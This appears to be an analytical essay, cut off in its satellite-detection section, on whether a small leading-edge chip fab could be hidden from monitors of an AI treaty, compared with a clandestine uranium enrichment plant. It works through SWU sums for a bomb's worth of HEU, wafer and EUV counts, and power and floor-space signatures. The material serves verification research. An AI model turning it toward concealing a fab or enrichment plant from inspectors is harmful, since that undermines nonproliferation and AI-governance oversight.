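# Could a Leading-Edge Chip Fab Be Hidden? A Comparison with Uranium Enrichment Plants

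## What an enrichment plant and a chip fab do, and what it means to hide one

Uranium enrichment plants and chip fabs are factories whose output matters to national security. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for nuclear weapons. A fab makes computer chips on discs of silicon, and the most advanced fabs make the processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built enrichment plants in secret, and Iran built one of its plants inside a mountain. Proposals for international agreements on AI often assume that no state could secretly build an advanced fab. Judging that assumption requires a rough understanding of how each kind of factory works and a clear definition of "secret".

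### Inside a centrifuge plant

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemistry and is only slightly heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by mass. The uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. Operators feed the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast, and the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Gas with slightly more uranium-235 leaves by one outlet, and the rest leaves by another.

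A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the uranium a little further. Enriched product comes out at one end and depleted waste, known as tails, at the other. Analysts state a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU) per year, the standard measure of how much enrichment it can do.

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) begins at 20%, and weapons use about 90%. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to all of these levels. According to a Georgia Tech article on inspectors' equipment, inspectors verified in April 2021 that Iran was using a series of centrifuges to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Going from 0.7% to 5% takes more than two-thirds of the separative work needed to reach 90%, because by then most of the unwanted uranium-238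 has been removed. Much of the enrichment work for a weapon has therefore already been done in making reactor fuel, which is one reason inspectors keep count of it.

A bomb requires only a small amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a state could make one from HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235, an amount it calls a significant quantity. As weapons-grade metal, this HEU would take up about a litre and a half.

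### How a wafer becomes an AI chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, then add a light-sensitive layer on top. A lithography machine projects a pattern on to that layer, a chemical developer washes part of it away, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the developer has left it bare. The fab repeats this cycle, with cleaning, polishing and measurement in between, until it has built the transistors and many layers of wiring above them. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps and spends around three months on the production line.

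Engineers measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer carries 60 large chips and 45 work, the yield is 75%. A fab with poor yield needs more wafer starts, and so more machines, to make the same number of working chips.

Lithography is the main limit on how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A fab can make finer patterns with DUV machines by exposing a layer several times, but this adds steps and usually lowers the yield.

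Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres, though the number doesn't measure any particular feature of the chip. A leading-edge fab uses the newest nodes and, outside China, normally relies on EUV. A mature-node fab runs processes of 28 nm and above. The 14 nm and 7 nm processes that don't use EUV fall between the two. They need to be considered separately because a state cut off from ASML's newest machines can still use them.

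A finished wafer needs several more steps to become AI chips. Workers test it, cut it up, and package each good processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips made in other fabs. The packaged chips then go into servers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly as the activities that a monitor would have to follow. Only a few companies can do some of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, counts three makers of HBM and finds no alternative to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield. A state with a hidden logic fab would therefore also have to hide the other steps, or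 obtain memory and packaging from unmonitored suppliers.

HEU keeps indefinitely, so a hidden enrichment plant could run for a year, make enough for a weapon and shut down. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a state that wanted lasting computing power would have to keep a fab running and hidden for much longer. It would also need a great many chips. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

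### Safeguards for uranium, and nothing similar for fabs

Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check nuclear material. The IAEA says they are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. It says inspectors visiting a state check whether the state has declared and accounted for all its nuclear material, and whether it is carrying out undeclared nuclear activities.

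It is much harder to establish that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity than to confirm that its declared material remains in peaceful use. For 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It drew the same conclusion for 31 more states, which had a basic comprehensive safeguards agreement but not the Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

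The history of this gap bears directly on fabs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces it to the negotiators of the basic agreements, who concentrated on declared facilities partly because a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle seemed too difficult for most states to build. Baker judges that this was true at the time but did not stay true for long. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had come close to a weapon through a secret programme, housed in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. States then asked the IAEA to look for undeclared sites as well, and negotiated the Additional Protocol to help it do so. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system, but a plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record.

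One argument now made for monitoring AI chips is that chip fab technology is too hard to copy in secret. The nuclear precedent is a good reason to ask how long that will remain true, though it does not show that the argument is wrong about fabs.

No agreement yet obliges states to declare their fabs or admit inspectors. In September 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same month, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* described the Pax Silica declaration, under which the United States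 and nine partners will run five working groups on protecting AI supply chains. As reported, none of these measures covers the declaration or inspection of fabs.

Even among the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only three include fab inspections, though six include some tracking of chip production.

### What "hidden" can mean

An undeclared site is a facility that a state was required to report but did not, even if it stands in plain view. No state is yet required to report a fab, so strictly speaking there are no undeclared fabs today, and any discussion of catching one assumes an agreement that does not exist. Whether a site is hidden is a separate question, and "hidden" covers situations that require quite different work from a monitor.

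In the simplest case, no outsider has seen the site. It may be underground, or no one may have looked in the right place. The monitor then has to find it, which gets easier as the site gets bigger or needs more from the outside world.

A site can also be visible without anyone recognising it. Satellites may photograph the building, perhaps for years, while analysts mistake it for a warehouse or another kind of factory. Iraq's secret buildings came close to this, since inspectors were working right beside them. Better pictures help only if the building looks different from the harmless ones around it. With a leading-edge fab, analysts may correctly identify the building as a chip factory but still be wrong about its node or product.

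Finally, the owner of a known site may hide part of its output. A declared enrichment plant could enrich uranium further than the state admits, so inspectors rely on cameras, seals and instruments that measure enrichment. A declared fab could make more AI chips than it reports. Some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues point out, so a working production line is weak evidence that a fab is making AI chips. They add that the finished chips are easy to tell apart, but inspectors would need access to them.

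Baker's sketch of a system for verifying stocks of AI chips describes three ways a state could make such chips in secret. The state could under-report the output of declared machines, install extra machines in a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab, which Baker describes as possible in theory. Detecting the first two calls for inspectors and instruments at the fab, while finding an undeclared fab calls for satellites, spies, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites.

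The claim that a fab is hard to hide applies mostly to sites that outsiders have not seen or have not recognised as fabs. It is much less reassuring about known fabs, and a state with a large legal chip industry might well prefer to hide output in one of those.

### When a monitor could find it

A monitor could find a hidden site during construction, during operation, or when its product turns up somewhere. Several proposals focus on construction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, includes surveillance of industrial development to spot new advanced fabs being built. Once a site is running, evidence could also come from power use, deliveries, staff who talk and, for uranium, particles that escape from the plant.

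A hidden plant's product can reveal it, but only after production has begun. HEU can sit in a vault, and outsiders may learn of it only when the state announces or tests a weapon. Chips, however, are useful only when they run, which takes electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about that size, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000 chips. A hidden fab's output could therefore escape notice if the state spread the chips across enough small sites.

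An extra 10,000 chips would also hardly show in the totals, because so many chips are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. From the remainder, they infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. However, anyone who opened a server might recognize the extra chips by their unfamiliar design.

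How useful detection is at each of these moments depends on timing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning that is reliable and comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Warning time, the interval between detection of a hidden site and its first significant output, measures how early the warning comes. Detecting a half-built shell gives the most warning time but the weakest evidence of the building's purpose. Once the product has appeared, there is little doubt about the purpose, but no warning time remains.

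### The claim to be tested

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In notes to the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI calls the AI chip supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate" because so few companies dominate it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants support the 5 nm node on which most AI chips depend. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and two or three firms dominate HBM. A longer paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI includes the same passage with the caveat that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips.

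According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and international rules backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because a fab of the required size and complexity is infeasible to build covertly. They expect this to remain true in the coming years.

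They also say that a covert fab would become feasible if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, because a violator could then make do with fewer or simpler chips. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre that held its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first. That may be right, but a fab can be easier to find than a small data centre and still go undetected.

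Baker notes that high-end chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out. A monitor of fabs would therefore have fewer suppliers to watch, but would lack one of the best tools that nuclear inspectors have. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious analogue for AI.

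MIRI's sentence combines two claims, that existing production is easy to monitor and that a secret copy would be hard to build. A handful of firms make nearly everything, which is strong evidence for the first claim but only indirect evidence for the second. If companies with ample money and strong commercial motives have failed to match ASML or TSMC, a government working in secret will probably fail too. This argument is persuasive for a state trying to copy the whole supply chain, but weaker for one that buys machines before an agreement starts, diverts them afterwards, or settles for worse chips.

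An analyst should start with quantity, because a site may be too small to matter or too large to hide. The comparison can use a hypothetical reference plant that makes one significant quantity of HEU a year and a hypothetical reference fab that makes 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. After establishing the size of each site, the analyst can ask what is visible from outside, which parts and machines the site must obtain, especially lithography machines, and what chemical or nuclear traces it gives off. The analyst can then judge what finding a site would prove and how much warning time it would leave. The analysis should be repeated for older chip processes and for a state that builds its own tools, because the small number of suppliers may no longer be an obstacle in those cases.

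## Decide how much hidden output has to be caught

A claim that a fab or an enrichment plant cannot be hidden means little without a threshold for how much hidden output has to be caught. The IAEA set one for uranium decades ago. Nobody has set one for chips, so the reference fab's output of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year is a choice that needs defending. Producing either amount requires a site much smaller than the commercial plants most people picture.

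### One significant quantity a year

The size of an enrichment plant follows from the separative work it has to do. *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard definition:

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\,\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

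One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, making this much takes about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 6,035 kg of tails. The value function is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the other two, gives 49 + 34,830 − 29,520, or about 5,360 SWU. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer 2014), a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the same total and a rule of thumb of 5,000 SWU. The reference plant does this much work in a year.

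Most of that effort goes into the early stages of enrichment, so the total drops steeply if the feed is already enriched. Boyer's figures in the table are for a product enriched to 90%. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by Holdren, assumes 93%, and the table scales Holdren's per-kilogram figures to 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 in the feed | Work for one significant quantity | Source |
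|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 5,360 SWU | Boyer |
| 3.5% | 1,980 SWU | Boyer |
| 5% | about 1,560 SWU | Holdren |
| 19.75% | 520 SWU | Boyer |
| 60% | about 140 SWU | Holdren |

Starting near 20% leaves about a tenth of the work, and starting at 60% leaves less than 3%.

The size of the plant that a monitor has to catch therefore depends on what enriched uranium the state already has. Holdren estimates that Iran had 440 kg of 60% enriched uranium before the June 2025 strikes, and calculates that about 1,500 SWU would turn it into 283 kg at 93%. That is more than ten significant quantities, for less than a third of the reference plant's annual work. The reference plant is the right benchmark for a state that has to start with natural uranium, but it is too large for one with a stock like Iran's that inspectors have lost track of. A state starting with natural uranium would also need somewhere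 to convert it into gas, and Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, expects that step to raise the risk of detection.

The reference plant's capacity of 5,360 SWU a year is tiny by commercial standards. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, one large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, and world capacity was about 63 million in 2025, more than ten thousand times that of the reference plant. Holdren estimates that Iran had 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year before the strikes. That was too little to fuel the country's one power reactor but equal to 11 to 19 reference plants. The physicist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria.

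A large declared plant could also produce this amount quickly. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that an operator who reconfigured one-eighth of a commercial plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year could make 17 significant quantities a month.

### A hundred thousand chips a year

The equivalent sum for chips needs no special unit:

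$$\text{wafers needed} = \frac{\text{chips wanted}}{\text{candidate dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}$$

A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. The H100's die measures about 814 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 86 such dies if none were lost at the edge. Some are lost because dies are rectangular and wafers are round, and a standard approximation puts the number of complete dies at about 63.

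Yield is much harder to estimate. Chipmakers keep their figures confidential, and a secret fab would probably do worse than TSMC, at least at first. A die doesn't have to be perfect, though, since Nvidia sells H100s with some of their processing units switched off. The table covers yields from poor to good. Its last column assumes 14 EUV layers per wafer, a common estimate for the H100's 5 nm generation.

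| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers a year | Wafer starts a month | EUV exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | 5,300 | 440 | 74,000 |
| 50% | 32 | 3,200 | 265 | 44,000 |
| 80% | 50 | 2,000 | 165 | 28,000 |

So 100,000 chips need only a few thousand wafers. When TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafer starts a month, and its largest sites in Taiwan exceed 100,000. Even at 30% yield, a fab of the size planned for Arizona would match the reference fab's annual output in about eight days. A state with a declared fab of that size could get the same output by diverting about one wafer in 45.

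One EUV machine would be enough for the reference fab. ASML rates one of its standard models, the NXE:3600D, at 160 wafers an hour, so a machine running for three-quarters of the hours in a year could make about 1.05 million exposures. At 30% yield, the fab needs 74,000, or 7% of that. Production settings often slow these machines below their rated speed, and a secret operator without ASML's engineers would lose many more hours to repairs, but one machine would still have enough capacity. Even if only 5% of the chips worked, the fab would need about 32,000 wafers and 444,000 exposures a year, less than half of what the machine could do.

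One EUV machine is therefore enough, although a fab with no spare would stop whenever it broke down. The hidden fab to worry about is a small line that starts a few hundred wafers a month and looks nothing like TSMC's plants. At three-quarters of its rated capacity and a 50% yield, a single EUV machine could pattern enough wafers for more than two million H100-class chips a year. A monitor that accounted for all but one of ASML's machines would therefore miss enough lithography capacity to supply the reference fab many times over.

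Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier chips today because the task is too complex and too large. The wafer count weakens the argument from size, at least for output, so their view has to rest mostly on complexity. They also suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Since one machine is already enough, there is a good case for starting to track equipment now.

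### What even a small line needs

A small line also needs machines for every step besides lithography, and several of those steps need different machines for different materials. A commercial fab chooses how many of each kind to buy so that all of them stay busy. A fab starting 265 wafers a month would still need at least one of each, though many would sit idle for much of the day.

The research centre imec runs a small line with EUV machines in Belgium, and the Japanese company Rapidus has built a similar pilot line in Hokkaido. These lines show that advanced chipmaking doesn't require an enormous factory. However, both had open help from ASML and the other toolmakers, and neither has had to make hundreds of thousands of large AI processors. They are weak evidence about what a state could do without the toolmakers' help.

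Memory would take more silicon than the processors. An 80 GB H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, each with eight memory dies, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks, or 4 million dies. At roughly 110 mm² a die, about 580 fit on a wafer, so the memory would take about 6,900 wafers even if every die worked. The processors would take 5,300 wafers at 30% yield. A state that wanted to hide the whole supply chain would need a memory fab that handled more wafers than its logic fab, plus a line to thin, stack and connect the dies.

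It might try to buy the stacks instead. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them, so a monitor would have just three sets of sales records to check. But the check would have to be fairly precise. If the world's 20.2 million AI chips carry an average of five stacks each, another half a million stacks would add only about 0.5% to the total.

Packaging is another hurdle. Each processor and its memory stacks sit on a silicon interposer, a thin slab that carries the dense wiring between them. Making the interposers and assembling the packages is a separate process with its own machines. A damaged package can waste a good processor and five good memory stacks, so packaging losses increase the number of processor and memory wafers needed.

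These extra operations may be larger than the logic line, which gives a monitor more chances to notice a hidden fab than the EUV count suggests.

### How many chips matter

Whether 100,000 H100-equivalents is a lot depends on what the monitor is trying to prevent. Four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model. The strictest, from Scher and colleagues, bans training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, while the two loosest allow up to $10^{27}$.

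Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. At the same rate, the chips the reference fab makes in a year would perform about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days. They would pass the strictest limit in a little over two hours and the loosest in about three months. Epoch AI's estimate assumes the chips run very efficiently. A less efficient project might take two or three times as long, but one year's production would still be enough to exceed all of these limits.

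The chips would not have to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could train a single model by combining many separate clusters of 5,000 chips, each cluster drawing about 6 MW. The reference fab would make enough chips for 20 such clusters in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor cannot rule out larger sites either, of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is actively concealing them.

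The same output looks modest beside the AI industry of 2026. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, making it one of the largest AI clusters at the time. The biggest sites now draw about a gigawatt, enough for a million H100-equivalents at the roughly 1 kW per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and newer chips do more with the same power. A state relying on the reference fab could not keep up with companies that were still free to expand. But if everyone else had stopped expanding, 100,000 chips might put it well above what the agreement allowed anyone to have.

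Some chips that already exist would probably also escape monitoring. A researcher at MIRI has guessed that an attempt to monitor existing chips would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The guess covers chips hidden before the agreement and gaming processors pooled for AI work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more precise estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that monitors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million would be about 300,000.

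Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. The reference fab would need more than six years to make that many. While smuggling on this scale remains possible, few states would bother with a secret fab, because it is a slow and difficult way to get chips.

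The fab becomes important once a monitor has closed the easier routes. If the first search missed only 10,000 chips, the reference fab would produce ten times as many in its first year. If the search missed 500,000, the fab would take five years to match them, and the hidden stock would be the more urgent problem. But chips are useful for only a few years and a fab can keep replacing them, so a hidden fab matters more the longer an agreement is meant to last.

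These comparisons make 100,000 a year a reasonable test case, but it is less well founded than the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU. The agency has used that figure since 1980, and it is tied to a nuclear explosive, whose physics doesn't change. Compute has no equivalent fixed reference point. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, so a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running longer. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification accepts that states will have to change what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve. There is also no agreement on which capability is dangerous, which is partly why the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

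The significant quantity is approximate, however, and its value is disputed. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA can't exclude the possibility of a bomb, and it includes an allowance for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, stresses that it is neither a critical mass nor the minimum needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the values for plutonium and HEU by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That cut would reduce the reference plant's annual work to about 670 SWU.

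Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections for an agency that is chronically short of money. Governments therefore accept a disputed figure, since inspectors need some number to plan around. They could adopt a figure for chips on the same basis, provided they agreed to revise it every year or two.

Any revision to the threshold would probably lower it, which would affect the two kinds of site differently. An enrichment plant is largely many copies of one machine, so its size shrinks roughly in line with its target output. A fab making 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would start only 17 to 44 wafers a month, but it would still need an EUV machine and at least one of every other tool. Unless the state could use an older process, a hidden fab could not be much smaller than that, however low the monitor set the threshold.

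## Compare what each building shows from outside

A hidden fab would be far smaller than TSMC's campuses, so an imagery or energy analyst needs figures for small sites. Researchers have published such figures for enrichment plants, but the analyst has to work out those for a leading-edge fab from much larger fabs, and some of a fab's needs hardly shrink with its size.

### Fordow and the reference plant

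*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) considers a plant much like the reference plant, with about 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. It would occupy roughly 500 m² and draw about 200 kW. Iran Watch allows more room, about 1 m² per machine, the spacing at Iran's Natanz plant. At that spacing, 1,000 machines would cover about 1,000 m², or two and a half basketball courts.

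More efficient centrifuges would need much less electricity. The World Nuclear Association gives about 50 kWh per SWU for modern commercial plants, so the reference plant's average power would be:

$$\frac{5{,}360\ \text{SWU} \times 50\ \text{kWh/SWU}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 31\ \text{kW}$$

Power demand is therefore realistically about 31 to 200 kW, no more than a large supermarket might use. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, writes that a single diesel generator could power a plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, and that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes the passage.

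Deliveries would be rare too. Natural uranium usually travels to enrichment plants in steel cylinders that each hold 8.4 tonnes of uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association. The reference plant needs about 6 tonnes a year, so one cylinder would last more than a year. A commercial plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year receives a cylinder about every other day.

Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, is about three times the size of the reference plant. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes two halls designed for eight cascades each, in tunnels that originally belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. According to Iran Watch, the design allowed for up to 2,976 centrifuges. These would take up about 3,000 m², or two ice hockey rinks, and draw about 600 kW at the 200 W per machine that Habib assumes, though Iran's own models may differ.

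The halls lie an estimated 80 to 90 m below the surface. Recent satellite images show five tunnel entrances, a large support building and a wide security perimeter, according to Cotovio and Lendon's *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*. Images from 2009, the year Western governments exposed the plant, also show excavation for what experts believe was a ventilation shaft. An analyst could tell from these features that somebody was building something important underground, but not that it was an enrichment plant, because a missile base or a command bunker could look much the same.

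The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) similarly describes centrifuge plants in general as having small footprints and few distinctive visual features. They also need little electricity and no cooling infrastructure, which makes them easier to build underground.

### A leading-edge fab at full size

TSMC makes 5 nm and 3 nm chips at Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. According to TSMC, the site was first planned to cover 42 hectares, with 950,000 m² of floor and more than 160,000 m² of cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Cleanroom made up about a sixth of the planned floor because offices and the machinery that supplies air, water, gases and power take up so much space. The site has since grown, and TSMC (2022) listed eight phases, each with 58,000 m² of cleanroom, about double that of a standard logic fab. One phase has nearly 20 times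 the space that Fordow's centrifuges need.

TSMC's company-wide totals give a rough idea of the power such a site needs. In 2023 TSMC used about 25 billion kWh of electricity and shipped the equivalent of about 12 million 300 mm wafers, which works out to roughly 2,000 kWh per wafer. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Breaks Ground on 5nm 'Fab 18' in Taiwan* puts the planned capacity of the first three phases at over a million wafers a year. At 2,000 kWh per wafer, those phases would draw about 230 MW. The true figure is probably higher, since TSMC's average includes older processes with fewer steps.

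A single EUV machine draws about a megawatt, roughly ten times as much as a DUV machine. A megawatt is more than 30 times the average power the whole reference plant would use with modern centrifuges.

An enrichment plant doesn't need most of the water, gas and waste-treatment systems that a chip fab does. TSMC's first fab in Arizona uses about 4.75 million gallons (18,000 m³) of water a day, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). About 65% of it is recycled. Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly in extremely pure water, so each fab needs its own purification plant and somewhere to treat the wastewater. Large fabs also use huge volumes of nitrogen, and many have a plant on or beside the site that separates it from air. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) also lists storage for bulk gases and hazardous materials, wastewater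 treatment, and equipment to clean the exhaust air.

TSMC's construction in Arizona was easy to see. The company bought 1,129 acres of undeveloped desert in December 2020 and began building the first fab in April 2021. In late 2024, NIST expected production to start in the first half of 2025 and counted more than 20,000 construction jobs and 6,000 manufacturing jobs across three fabs. The figures for Fab 18 are 23,500 construction jobs and 11,300 permanent ones. TSMC now plans six logic fabs in Arizona, with more to follow.

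Anyone with a commercial satellite subscription could find a site like these.

### Scale the fab down

The reference fab makes 2,000 to 5,300 wafers a year, 0.2% to 0.5% of the planned capacity of Fab 18's first three phases. If everything shrank in proportion, the cleanroom would cover 320 to 850 m², about the same as the reference plant's centrifuge hall. The fab would draw 0.5 to 1.2 MW of power. Water use, scaled from the 20,000 wafer starts a month that TSMC first planned for Arizona, would be 150 to 400 m³ a day, about what a village of one or two thousand people uses. The workforce would be 8 to 21 people.

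The last figure shows the flaw in the method, since twenty people could not run and repair a full set of advanced chipmaking tools around the clock. The low end of the power figure is also too low, since a single EUV machine needs more.

The cleanroom has to be large enough to hold at least one of every tool. Imec's cleanroom in Belgium covers about 12,000 m², though the centre uses it for many kinds of research. A minimal leading-edge line might fit in 4,000 to 10,000 m². Fab 18 draws an estimated 1.4 kW per square metre of cleanroom, and at that rate the small line would draw roughly 6 to 14 MW. Leaving tools idle would not save much power, because their pumps, heaters and chillers stay on and the cleanroom's fans keep running.

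| Sign | Reference plant | Fab 18, first three phases | Reference fab, scaled by output | Reference fab, with a full set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production floor | 500–1,000 m² | over 160,000 m² | 320–850 m² | 4,000–10,000 m² |
| Average power | 31–200 kW | about 230 MW | 0.5–1.2 MW | 6–14 MW |
| Permanent staff | a few dozen | 4,000 | 8–21 | probably hundreds |

The figures in the last column are estimates that could easily be off by a factor of two, but they are good enough to compare the small line with the reference plant. Fab 18's first three phases have at least 160 times the reference plant's production floor, while the small line has between 4 and 20 times as much. The full-size fab uses more than 1,000 times as much power as the reference plant, and the small line uses between 30 and 450 times as much. Power is therefore a much better sign of a fab than floor area, at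 least for an analyst who can measure it.

These figures cover only the logic line. Hidden memory and packaging lines would take up at least as much space again, on the same site or elsewhere.

Several other requirements don't shrink in proportion to output. The water purification plant has to reach the same purity for ten wafers a day as for a thousand. EUV machines need a continuous supply of hydrogen, and other tools use gases that are toxic or catch fire in air, so the site needs safe storage and exhaust treatment however few wafers it makes. The floor under the lithography machine has to be as steady as TSMC's. Fabs usually achieve this with a very thick concrete slab that has a grid of holes for airflow. Few other kinds of factory have such a slab, and it is visible from above until the builders cover it.

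### What satellites and meters can measure

Much of the literature on AI agreements assumes that monitors would spot such a building. Wasil and colleagues propose using visual and thermal signatures to detect unauthorised chip manufacturing as well as data centres. However, their evidence about heat concerns the processors in data centres, and a small fab gives off less heat than a large data centre.

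The main difficulty in finding either building by satellite is now knowing which of millions of industrial buildings to look at. By 2021, according to the Federal Foreign Office, several commercial satellites could distinguish details smaller than half a metre, and constellations of small satellites photographed the whole planet daily. At that resolution, a 500 m² hall and a 5,000 m² cleanroom are both plainly visible if they stand above ground. Radar satellites can also work through cloud and at night.

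Software can do some of the searching by flagging new construction for a person to check, but machine-learning tools need many examples. The Federal Foreign Office raises this problem for warhead storage sites, which are few and have no obvious common appearance. Leading-edge fabs are also few. They have more features in common, but almost all the examples are enormous, so software trained on them might miss a small one.

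Thermal images were much coarser in 2021, when the only commercial thermal sensors in orbit had resolutions of 90 and 120 m. The Federal Foreign Office expected no improvement soon. But in 2023 the British company SatVu launched a thermal camera with a resolution of 3.5 m, although it failed within months.

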